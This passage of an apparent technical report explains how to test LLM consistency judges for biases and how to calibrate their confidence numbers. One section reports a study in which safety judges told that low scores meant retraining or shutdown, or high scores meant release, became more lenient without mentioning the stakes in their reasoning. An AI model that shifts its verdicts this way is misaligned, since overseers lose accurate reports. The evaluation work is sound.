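A model may answer "yes" to both "Do these statements contradict each other?" and "Can both statements be true?" without being biased towards "yes". It may be using a loose definition of "contradict" that includes pragmatic contradictions, in which both statements can be true. Both prompts therefore need the same definition of a contradiction. A third question, "Is it impossible for both statements to be true?", helps to separate a bias towards "yes" or "no" from a loose definition, because it should get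 the same answer as the first question and the opposite answer to the second.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with labels such as "compatible" and "incompatible" removes the lean towards a particular word, though the judge may still favour whichever label comes first. Reversing the order of the labels can test for this. The effect of rewording may also depend on the task. *JudgeSense*, a benchmark that rephrases judges' prompts without changing their meaning, found that judgments of factual accuracy were highly stable, while judgments of coherence varied much more between judges.

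### Negated questions

"Can these statements not both be true?" is a poor question even for people, because "yes" could mean either that they can or that they can't. Models make errors with negation even when the meaning is clear. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

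Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how smaller models process negation. The word "not" weakens the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens parts that promote another city, such as Paris. If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model still gives that answer. These were open questions with many acceptable answers, so the error rates won't carry over directly to a judge with two labels. The mechanism could still matter, because a judge that strongly associates a pair with "contradiction" may return that label even when the question has been reversed.

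The form of the negation also affects accuracy. Hasan and colleagues compared questions that begin "Is it incorrect that…?" with ones that begin "Is it not correct that…?", and found that accuracy differed by up to 64 points between ways of negating the same content. Part of the gap may arise because people often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement.

Two studies of other tasks suggest ways to test for this. *FramingQA* (2026) asks each question in a plain and a negated form, which reverses the right answer but keeps the same option named in the question. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) asks a model which answers are correct and then which are incorrect. A consistency judge could be tested the second way by giving it a list of statement pairs and asking which contradict each other, then asking in a new conversation which are compatible. Each pair should appear in exactly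 one of the two answers. The simplest way to reduce the problem is to keep negation out of the question and the label names, since the statements will often contain some already.

### Swapping the two statements

Contradiction is symmetric, so swapping the two statements shouldn't change the verdict. The effect of order is therefore one of the few things researchers can test without gold labels.

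Models might plausibly fail the test because entailment depends on order, so a model that has learned from NLI pairs may treat the first statement as a fact and the second as a claim to check. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) raised the problem for trained classifiers, which may not learn from the photo-caption pairs that contradiction is symmetric. The paper compared accuracy on contradictory pairs before and after reversing them. One of its models first separated contradictions from everything else, then decided between entailment and neutral.

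Few published results show how swapping the order of two items affects a language model's verdict. In a related check, Lin and colleagues asked models to compare people's birth dates, presenting each pair of people in both orders. They counted the answers that couldn't fit into a single order of birth, such as "A was born before B" and "B was born before A". Their score also counts contradictions among three or more people, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, so it doesn't isolate the effect of swapping.

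To run a swap test on a consistency judge:

1. Make each statement readable without the other. "She buys coffee everyday" makes sense after "Cassie hates coffee" but not before it, so "She" has to become "Cassie".
2. Remove labels such as "premise" and "hypothesis", and keep each statement's date and context with it when it moves.
3. Run every pair twice in the original order and once in the swapped order, each time in a new conversation.
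4. Calculate the excess, and count how many verdicts changed in each direction.

Another check is to give the judge the same statement twice. De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, asked models whether mathematical statements entailed themselves, and the models failed in 3 of 2,312 cases. One failure was on "We do not include any guiding examples." The model correctly explained that the two sentences were identical but labeled them neutral.

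If the judge returns scores, averaging the scores from both orders removes the order effect, because each statement appears once in each position. Lukassen and colleagues did this for decision models that compare answers. It meant running each comparison twice, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. If the judge returns only verdicts, someone has to decide how to handle pairs whose verdict changes with the order. Flagging a pair only if both verdicts are "contradiction" reduces false alarms but misses more contradictions, and flagging it if either verdict is "contradiction" has the opposite effect. If the verdict changes for only a few pairs, it is usually better to have a person review them.

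Passing the swap test doesn't make a judge accurate. One that answers "no contradiction" every time passes perfectly.

### Believable statements

A model may judge two compatible statements inconsistent because both are absurd, like the earlier pair about Abraham Lincoln being somebody's mother. It may also miss a contradiction between two statements that each sound reasonable. Psychologists have long known that people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) calls this a content effect and cites several studies that found such effects in language models. In one of them, models tended to accept plausible conclusions as valid whether or not they followed from the premises.

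*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured the effect on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but most people know that the conclusion is false. Of 14 models, 12 were more accurate when logic and common sense pointed the same way. The average difference was 10.8 points, but it varied enormously:

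| Model | Logic matches intuition | Logic conflicts with intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (reasons before answering) | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |

The best models of 2025 had nearly lost this bias on syllogisms. Reasoning before answering didn't guarantee that, as the Qwen model shows.

An experiment on beliefs comes closer to judging consistency. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always "yes", but the models often got it wrong when X was false. In 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether X was true. On false claims, they were right 25% of the time when they did this and 76% of the time when they didn't.

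Changing the instructions gave better evidence that fact-checking caused the errors. For "I believe", "I think" and two similar phrases, accuracy on false claims averaged 48%. It fell to 37% when the prompt required fact-checking and rose to 81% when the prompt forbade it. So the models could mostly answer the question they had been asked, but often judged whether the claim was true instead.

The experiment supports including "Don't check whether either statement is true in fact" in a consistency prompt, though it asked about a single statement and didn't test compatibility. A judge can be tested by comparing how often it wrongly flags compatible pairs as inconsistent when both statements are true, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", and when both are false, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1950". If it flags the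 false pairs more often, it is checking facts.

Contradictory pairs need a different test, because two true statements can't contradict each other. One option is to replace real names with invented ones, which makes it harder for the judge to use background knowledge but should usually leave the verdict the same. The replacement can also reduce the bias, but it sometimes removes useful knowledge. If a president is invented, the judge can't use the fact that the assassination happened only once, so it may treat a report that places it in Texas and another that places it in Washington as descriptions of two events.

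### Position

The best-known bias of judges that compare answers is position bias, which means choosing an answer partly because it came first or second. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of five language models released in 2026, swapping two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. The excess was 37 per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, which are older. All eight decision models had the bias, with an excess of up to 24 per 100, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

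Other studies disagree about how common this bias is. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost none in five models, including GPT-4o, but cites *JudgeSense*, in which eight of nine judges kept choosing the first answer. The difference may come from the tests. Soumik gave the judges two identical answers and let them call a tie, which is easy when the texts are the same. Lukassen and colleagues asked which of two different answers was better, so the order could more easily affect their judges' choices.

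These results are most relevant when a judge picks the more consistent of two documents, or when a decision model makes the judgments, as in the ContraDoc tests described earlier. An ordinary consistency judge doesn't choose between the statements, so the results don't show how swapping them would affect its verdict. The swap test measures that effect directly.

### Length, tone and formatting

Early studies found that judges preferred longer answers. Recent results are mixed, and some judges now prefer shorter ones. Soumik expanded 50 answers to almost three times their length without making them better. He subtracted the share of cases in which the judge preferred the short version from the share in which it preferred the long one:

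| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 |
| GPT-4o | −4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 |

The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. But Lukassen and colleagues found a clearer preference for brevity in newer models. When they padded the better of two answers, all five of the 2026 language models switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padded answers. Soumik's judges still preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful, choosing the complete version over one with its end cut off in 88% to 100% of cases.

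Tone and formatting can matter more than length. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models also reacted strongly to tone. Some of this effect may be justified, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. Soumik found that four of his five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

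The effect of length is harder to predict for consistency. A longer statement makes more claims that could contradict something, so a judge that flags long statements more often may be right to do so. One way to test for length bias is to add a harmless sentence to one statement, such as "The company published this policy on its website", and check whether the verdict changes. Rewriting a statement in a different tone tests for tone bias in the same way, provided that the rewrite keeps every number, negation and exception. Nobody has shown that tone or formatting biases consistency verdicts, but removing headings, bold type and similar formatting from both statements has almost no downside, as long as no heading supplies a condition the judge needs.

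### When a model checks its own text

People often ask a model to check its own draft for contradictions. If models favour their own writing, they may judge it too leniently. But a model may also give its own text a high score because the text is good. Recent studies use different methods to separate favouritism from quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people and nine models score more than 5,000 answers that the same nine models had written. They then estimated how much each judge's score rose when it was judging its own work, after accounting for the human score. In simplified form:

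judge's score = usual leniency + β × human score + γ (only for the judge's own answers)

Here β is how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is its self-preference, the amount it adds to scores for its own answers. In their illustration, leniency is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. With real data, they found a positive γ for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both also favoured other models from their own companies. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

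In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human scores with the combined choices of three other models. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while its rival, Llama 3.1 70B, chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time and the three outside judges chose them 54.5% of the time. An outside standard is necessary because comparing Qwen with Llama alone would suggest a mild self-preference that the judges' choices don't support. By this standard, self-preference was large in very small models and close to zero in big ones, at 42 points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2 points for one with 14 billion. The outside judges are an imperfect standard, though, because they agreed with people on only 74% of a sample.

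Style may explain part of the remaining self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in one style, self-preference in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 19 points to 7. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style entirely by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But most judges also scored those seven models' selections highly, and two judges gave nearly everything the same score. After Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the selections and left out those two judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 on a 7-point scale.

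These results suggest that self-preference in strong models is often small when the judge doesn't know who wrote the text. None of the three studies tested whether a model overlooks its own contradictions, which could happen even without self-preference if the model makes the same mistake when it checks a text as when it wrote it.

A model's bias toward its own texts is easier to measure for consistency than for quality, because planted contradictions provide known correct answers. Suppose model A misses 30% of the contradictions planted in its own texts and 20% of those planted in model B's, while an unrelated model, C, misses 25% and 20%. A's texts are 5 points harder for C, so 5 points of A's 10-point gap remain unexplained. The contradictions planted in both sets of texts should be similar in type and difficulty, and a third party should write them. Since a planted contradiction isn't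 the model's own mistake, a second test should use real contradictions that people have found in the models' drafts. If A still misses many more contradictions in its own texts than their difficulty explains, the obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge.

### Labels, earlier verdicts and supplied notes

Telling a judge who wrote something can affect its scores more than who actually wrote it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled selections as the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. The true source of a selection had little effect, but all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The average difference on each of the four qualities they scored was between 0.29 and 0.57 points.

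*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then those labelled as an ordinary person's, a language model's and an unknown author's, in that order. Switching the "expert" and "unknown" labels between two answers caused an 18-point change in how often the judge chose the first one. The judges also favoured answers with a recent date, and their explanations almost never mentioned the labels. By contrast, when Lukassen and colleagues attached the names of strong and weak models to answers, none of the 2026 language models reacted enough to count as biased. Their prompt told the judges to ignore the names, which may have helped.

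All these judges were rating quality, so the effect on consistency judgments remains untested. An author label could make a judge explain away a conflict in a text labelled as an expert's, or look harder for one in a text labelled as a model's. Putting different labels on the same pairs would test this. The remedy is to leave out the author's name unless it affects the meaning, as it does when two people report their own opinions. Dates usually have to stay because they help show whether the statements are about the same time.

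Earlier verdicts can also influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) covers cases in which the judge sees the score from a previous round and shifts its own score toward it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment in which positive or negative earlier turns in a conversation changed the later judgments of 12 models, mostly on items the models were uncertain about. If someone checks hundreds of pairs in one long conversation, earlier turns could affect later verdicts. Starting a new conversation for each pair, with no earlier scores or verdicts, avoids this.

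Supplied notes are harder to deal with, because they are often useful. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave four judges a record to use when checking whether documents were out of date. The record reduced false alarms, but when it had gaps, the judges missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three of the judges caught most of those faults again, but the false alarms came back too. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to ignoring it, instead of weighing it case by case. The test for missed faults used only 24 pairs, but anyone who gives a consistency judge a summary or list of changes should also run some pairs without it.

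### Telling the judge what depends on its verdict

A prompt might include the consequences of a failed check, such as a delayed product or a withdrawn model. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such information affects safety judgments. Three judges labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four versions of the prompt. One version gave no consequences. Each of the others gave one: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or release to millions of users for high scores.

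The judges tended to become more lenient. The largest drop came with the promise of release, when the share of borderline harmful responses that a version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Gupta and colleagues had expected this promise to make judges stricter. They had expected the threat of shutdown to have the strongest effect, but it reduced the same share by only 2.3 percentage points.

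The statistical evidence is weaker than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They report that 58 of 72 comparisons showed leniency, but this count includes comparisons with no change. The three kinds of consequence also share a baseline, so a baseline that happened to be strict would make all three look lenient. Each judge labelled each response only once per prompt, and the DeepSeek-R1 judge used a setting that makes its answers vary, so some of its 9.8-point drop could be chance. But the two judges with more stable settings also became more lenient on these borderline responses under all three prompts, by 4 to 7 points.

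A keyword search of all 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so someone who read only the explanations would have missed the effect. The study didn't test consistency, but a judge might similarly report fewer contradictions if it is told that a report will have bad consequences for someone. Running the same pairs with and without the sentence about consequences, several times each, would test for this. That sentence doesn't help the judge compare the statements, so it's better to leave it out.

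### Which remedies work

Instructions seem to work best when the judge has misunderstood the task. Forbidding fact-checking greatly improved the answers to Nguyen and Salim's questions. But telling eight decision models to ignore the order of two answers did not remove position bias from any of them. Running the comparison in both orders is safer than asking the judge to ignore the order.

Soumik compared several remedies on 400 pairs of answers that people had already judged. The best remedy combined judging each pair in both orders, reasoning step by step and scoring five criteria. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough that they could be due to chance. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 71% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet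 4, which cost about 15 times as much. However, the method recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order, and people had also labelled some pairs as ties. Part of the gain may therefore come from recording more ties, which a consistency judge with only two labels can't do.

Asking for a verdict also avoids some problems with grades and rankings. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four LLM judges score summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency with their source. They calculated how wide a range around each score had to be to include the human score at least 90% of the time. On average, the range covered between 4.5 and 5 of the five possible scores, so the judge's score was almost no help in predicting the human one. When the judges compared summaries in pairs, their choices were circular (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A) at least once for between a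 third and two-thirds of the documents, depending on the judge and the quality being compared.

Running every pair in both orders and with opposite questions takes four requests instead of one. Rechecking only the uncertain verdicts takes fewer. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests on decision models, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts with probabilities below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, an emotional tone, or an invented citation attached to the better answer, reversed even confident verdicts. Rechecking uncertain pairs therefore won't catch every bias, and anything the judge doesn't need should be removed from the prompt before the first run.

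## Asking for a confidence number and measuring its calibration

To recheck only the uncertain verdicts, people need a confidence number for each verdict. Most language models will give one when asked. Before relying on it, people need to know what it is the probability of and whether it matches how often the model is right.

### The chance of being right and the chance of a conflict

A judge that answers "no contradiction" with a confidence of 0.8 gives its verdict an 80% chance of being right. It therefore gives the statements a 20% chance of conflicting. With two labels, the conversion is simple:

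- If the verdict is "contradiction", the chance of a conflict equals the confidence.
- If the verdict is "no contradiction", the chance of a conflict is 1 minus the confidence.

An editor who wants to read the most likely contradictions first should sort by the probability of a contradiction, because sorting by the model's confidence in its verdict would put "no contradiction, 0.95" above "contradiction, 0.7". Someone choosing which verdicts to recheck needs the confidence.

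The LegalWiz prompt asks for a "confidence" and explains it only as certainty, though its sample answer suggests certainty about the verdict. Mantravadi and colleagues used this number to combine GPT-4o's verdict with the NLI model's. When the two disagree, their formula picks the verdict with the higher confidence. Suppose the NLI model reports a contradiction at 0.6 and GPT-4o answers "no contradiction". If GPT-4o gives its confidence as 0.8, the chance that its verdict is right, the combined verdict is "no contradiction". If it gives 0.2, the chance of a contradiction, the combined verdict is "contradiction", even though both numbers express the same judgment.

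When there are only two labels, a program can catch some of these mix-ups by checking for a confidence below 0.5, which would mean the other verdict is more likely.

A confidence number near 0.5 can also mean either that the input is ambiguous or that the model lacks knowledge, two sources of uncertainty that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. More context or a stronger model may help when the model lacks knowledge, but when a sentence has two reasonable readings, a person needs to choose between them. The "unclear" label in the criteria above helps to keep ambiguous pairs separate.

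### Four ways to get a number

| Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the judge | Text access only | A few more words, or a second request |
| Read token probabilities | Access to the probabilities of the judge's next word | Almost nothing extra |
| Count verdicts over repeated samples | Text access, and answers that can vary | About ten times as much for ten samples |
| Train a probe | The model's internal states and a set of labelled verdicts | Training once, then almost nothing per verdict |

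**Asking for a confidence number** works with any model, but the number can depend on when you ask. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek Flash answered 91% of 99 trivia questions correctly. When asked about the same answers in a second request, it gave an average confidence of 78%. The numbers it had given alongside its answers were much closer to its accuracy.

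Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Their paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), compares asking a model about "your answer" with putting the same answer in the user's message and asking about "the answer".

**Token probabilities** show how likely the model was to write each possible next word. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took the 100 most likely first tokens, added up the probabilities of those that spell "yes" and those that spell "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. For example, if "yes" has 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The combined total before rescaling, here 0.8, is also worth recording, because a low total means the model was likely to write something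 other than a verdict. Villuri and colleagues found that this can happen often.

Some providers of closed models don't reveal these probabilities. The probabilities are also harder to interpret when the judge reasons before answering, because the probability of the word "contradiction" then depends on that reasoning, which may be wrong.

**Counting** turns eight "contradiction" verdicts out of ten into a probability of 0.8. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried 5 to 30 samples and got the best results with ten. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0.7. At 0, the ten verdicts would nearly always be the same. Some services don't let users set the temperature, including the one Meyer and colleagues used for Claude Sonnet 5.

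Counting how many repeated samples agree measures how stable a verdict is rather than how likely it is to be right. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer.

A **probe** is a small formula that uses the numbers inside the model as it finishes its answer to estimate whether its verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues trained theirs on judges that compared two responses, using a collection of about 23,000 labelled comparisons. Their probe was better calibrated than the other methods on most of their test sets. People who can only reach a model through a provider's website or programming interface usually can't see these numbers, and few projects on consistency have thousands of labelled verdicts.

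A model can do well on one of these methods and badly on another, so a report should name the method along with the number.

### Scales and wording

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested confidence scales on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, six models each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

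In a second comparison, a scale from 0 to 20 worked better for all seven models, raising Dai and Wang's measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by 2% to 10%. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. The benefit of the 0 to 20 scale is small and may not carry over to contradictions, but switching to it takes no extra work.

Dai and Wang's results suggest that it's a mistake to ask for a number from 50 to 100, even though a confidence below 50% makes no sense with two labels. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models kept giving numbers near the top, and confidence became less informative for all six. Unusual ranges caused more trouble. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave answers well outside the range 21% of the time.

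*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale (0 to 1, a percentage, or 0 to 10) and the word, asking for a "probability", "confidence" or "certainty". Larger models gave more stable answers across these prompts. In *Look It Up* (2025), two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a number from 0 to 1 produced scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. That is high, but uniform shifts don't affect correlation. If the second wording had added 0.1 to every score, the correlation would have been perfect, but many scores could still have crossed a cut-off and changed the verdict.

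Meyer and colleagues measured how often rewording a confidence question moves a score across a cut-off. They kept each answer fixed and asked about it again, once in different words and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. Some of the movement for Claude Sonnet 5 may be random variation, since they didn't repeat the original wording for comparison. It is still worth rechecking a cut-off after editing the prompt used to choose it.

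Explaining the scale at least removes doubt about what the number means. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines the number as the likelihood that the answer is correct and explains what 0, 70 and 100 stand for. A consistency judge can give the chance of a conflict directly:

> How likely are A and B to contradict each other under the criteria above? Answer with a whole number from 0 (certainly compatible) to 20 (certainly contradictory). Use 10 if they are equally likely to be compatible or contradictory.

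A program can divide the answer by 20 and check that it fits the verdict. A verdict of "no contradiction" with an answer of 16 would suggest that the model misread the question.

Models also tend to choose the ends of a scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models premise–hypothesis pairs and asked how likely the hypothesis was, before and after one more piece of information. Asking for five estimates with weights and averaging them reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale by 7 to 39 percentage points in all 15 set-ups. In most set-ups, the averages also changed less in response to the new information. The dataset gives only whether the probability should rise or fall, so it can't show whether the smaller changes were less accurate.

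### What models mean by "unlikely"

Words such as "likely" are easier to read than numbers but harder to score. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 such expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but most gave higher numbers for "unlikely" and "improbable". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. A reader who sees a model write "a conflict is unlikely" may therefore think a conflict is less probable than the number the model would give.

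Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a new request, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Mistral 7B missed by 27 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Asking for an explanation sometimes made the answers worse. GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale in at least one answer and gave "impossible" a 90% chance.

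If a model has to report its confidence in words, the prompt can define them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The "extremely unlikely" standard for contradictions also needs a definition, so that the judge knows whether it means 10% or 1%.

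### ECE and the Brier score

Suppose people have checked 100 verdicts from a judge that always states a confidence of 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 10.95 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | | 19.95 |

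Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Here it is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.12. The judge's confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. It is too high at 0.95 and 0.80, and correct at 0.60.

The Brier score doesn't use groups. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

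Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Each of the 48 right verdicts at 0.95 adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025, for a total of 10.95. The three groups add up to 19.95, so the Brier score is 19.95 / 100, or about 0.20. A perfect judge would score 0, and one that always stated 0.5 would score 0.25.

Lower Brier scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the verdict's actual chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, stating 0.80 gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 0.95 gives 0.18 and stating 0.60 gives 0.20. This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, unlike ECE.

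When confidence takes many values, ECE also depends on how the verdicts are grouped, often into ten confidence ranges of equal width. Dai and Wang warn that ECE becomes unstable when nearly all the stated confidences are 95 or 100, because most groups are then almost empty. Small groups also exaggerate the error. A perfectly calibrated judge would often get five or seven of ten verdicts right at 0.60 confidence, and ECE would count the difference from six as miscalibration.

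A more serious problem for consistency judges is that overconfidence in one verdict can cancel out underconfidence in the other. Suppose a judge gives 50 verdicts of "contradiction", of which 32 are right, and 50 of "no contradiction", of which 48 are right, all with a stated confidence of 0.80. Overall, 80 of 100 are right, so the ECE is 0, even though the judge is right in only 64% of the first group and 96% of the second. The gaps appear if each confidence is converted to the probability of a contradiction before grouping, so that 0.80 for "no contradiction" becomes 0.20. Each group is then off by 16 points. The conversion doesn't change the Brier score, because it flips both the probability and the outcome for "no contradiction" verdicts, which leaves the squared error the same.

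Wrong gold labels distort both measures. Meyer and colleagues checked their models' apparent errors by hand and found that several of the answers were correct. A correct verdict scored against a wrong label makes the model look overconfident. If 3 of the 12 errors at 0.95 in the table were labelling mistakes, the true ECE would be 0.09 instead of 0.12.

### A calibrated judge that can't sort cases

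Suppose another judge gives the same 100 verdicts but always states a confidence of 0.75. Since 75 of its verdicts are right, its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.19, also slightly better than the first judge's. But its confidence numbers are all the same, so they don't help anyone choose which verdicts to recheck.

Separating right verdicts from wrong ones is called discrimination, and AUROC can measure it. Earlier in this report, AUROC compared contradictory pairs with compatible ones. Studies of confidence usually use it to measure discrimination, so it is important to check which of the two a paper reports. The judge that always states 0.75 scores 50% on discrimination, the same as guessing.

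The first judge's AUROC is 59%. Rechecking the 40 verdicts it gave at 0.80 or 0.60 confidence would find 13 of its 25 errors, while rechecking 40 at random would find about 10, so its confidence is only a little better than chance at picking out errors. Lowering its confidence to match its accuracy, by stating 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 for the three groups, would reduce its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.18. Its AUROC would still be 59%, because the verdicts would stay in the same order.

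### A check that needs no labels

Two statements either conflict or can both be true, so the probabilities for these two possibilities must sum to 1. To check this, someone can ask for each probability in a separate conversation and calculate:

gap = P(they conflict) + P(they can both be true) − 1

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) describes a general version of this test. Exactly one of the two claims must be true, and both must concern the same thing at the same time. For a consistency judge, both questions therefore need the same strict definition of consistency.

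The average gap shows whether the judge leans towards "yes" or "no", much like the paired questions in the section on biases. The average absolute gap also includes errors that cancel out across pairs in the plain average. Repeating identical questions shows how much of the gap is random.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 160 items, each with three possible labels. For 100 of them, the labels were entailment, neutral and contradiction. They asked for the probability that each label applied and the probability that it didn't:

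| Source of the probabilities | Average size of the gap |
|---|---|
| Jev, a decision model | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases, judging by its token probabilities. Its stated probabilities leaned slightly the other way, so part of the problem comes from the method used to extract the probability. The results for "contradiction" were less extreme, with a gap of about 0.1 for both Jev and Qwen's token probabilities.

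A gap of 0.1 matters more at some probabilities than at others. If a judge gives 0.5 to "they conflict" and 0.6 to "they can both be true", the first answer implies a 50% chance of a conflict and the second implies 40%. If the answers are 0.01 and 0.89, the chance is either 1% or 11%. When contradictions are rare, that difference could determine whether an editor sees the pair.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a measure that takes this into account. They treat the two probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate how much a trader could win whatever the truth turns out to be. If a is the probability that the statements conflict and b is the probability that they can both be true, the guaranteed profit is:

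V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For answers of 0.7 and 0.5:

- √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.592
- √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.387
- V = −2 ln(0.979) = 0.043

The trader makes this profit by moving the prices to about 0.60 and 0.40, which sum to 1. The market pays according to the logarithm of each price, so if the statements conflict, the trader loses 0.147 on the first bet and gains 0.190 on the second. If they don't conflict, the trader gains 0.277 and loses 0.234. The profit is 0.043 in both cases.

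Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this pair of answers clearly fails. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, right at the limit, while answers of 0.01 and 0.89 score 0.057, even though the sum of each pair is 0.1 away from 1.

As with the swap test, a judge can pass without being useful, for example by giving every pair a 3% chance of conflicting and a 97% chance of being compatible. Paleka and colleagues found that the more consistent forecasting systems they studied tended to have better Brier scores, but adjusting a system's answers to make them consistent didn't make its forecasts more accurate. Likewise, replacing 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.60 and 0.40 would remove the inconsistency without showing whether the statements conflict.

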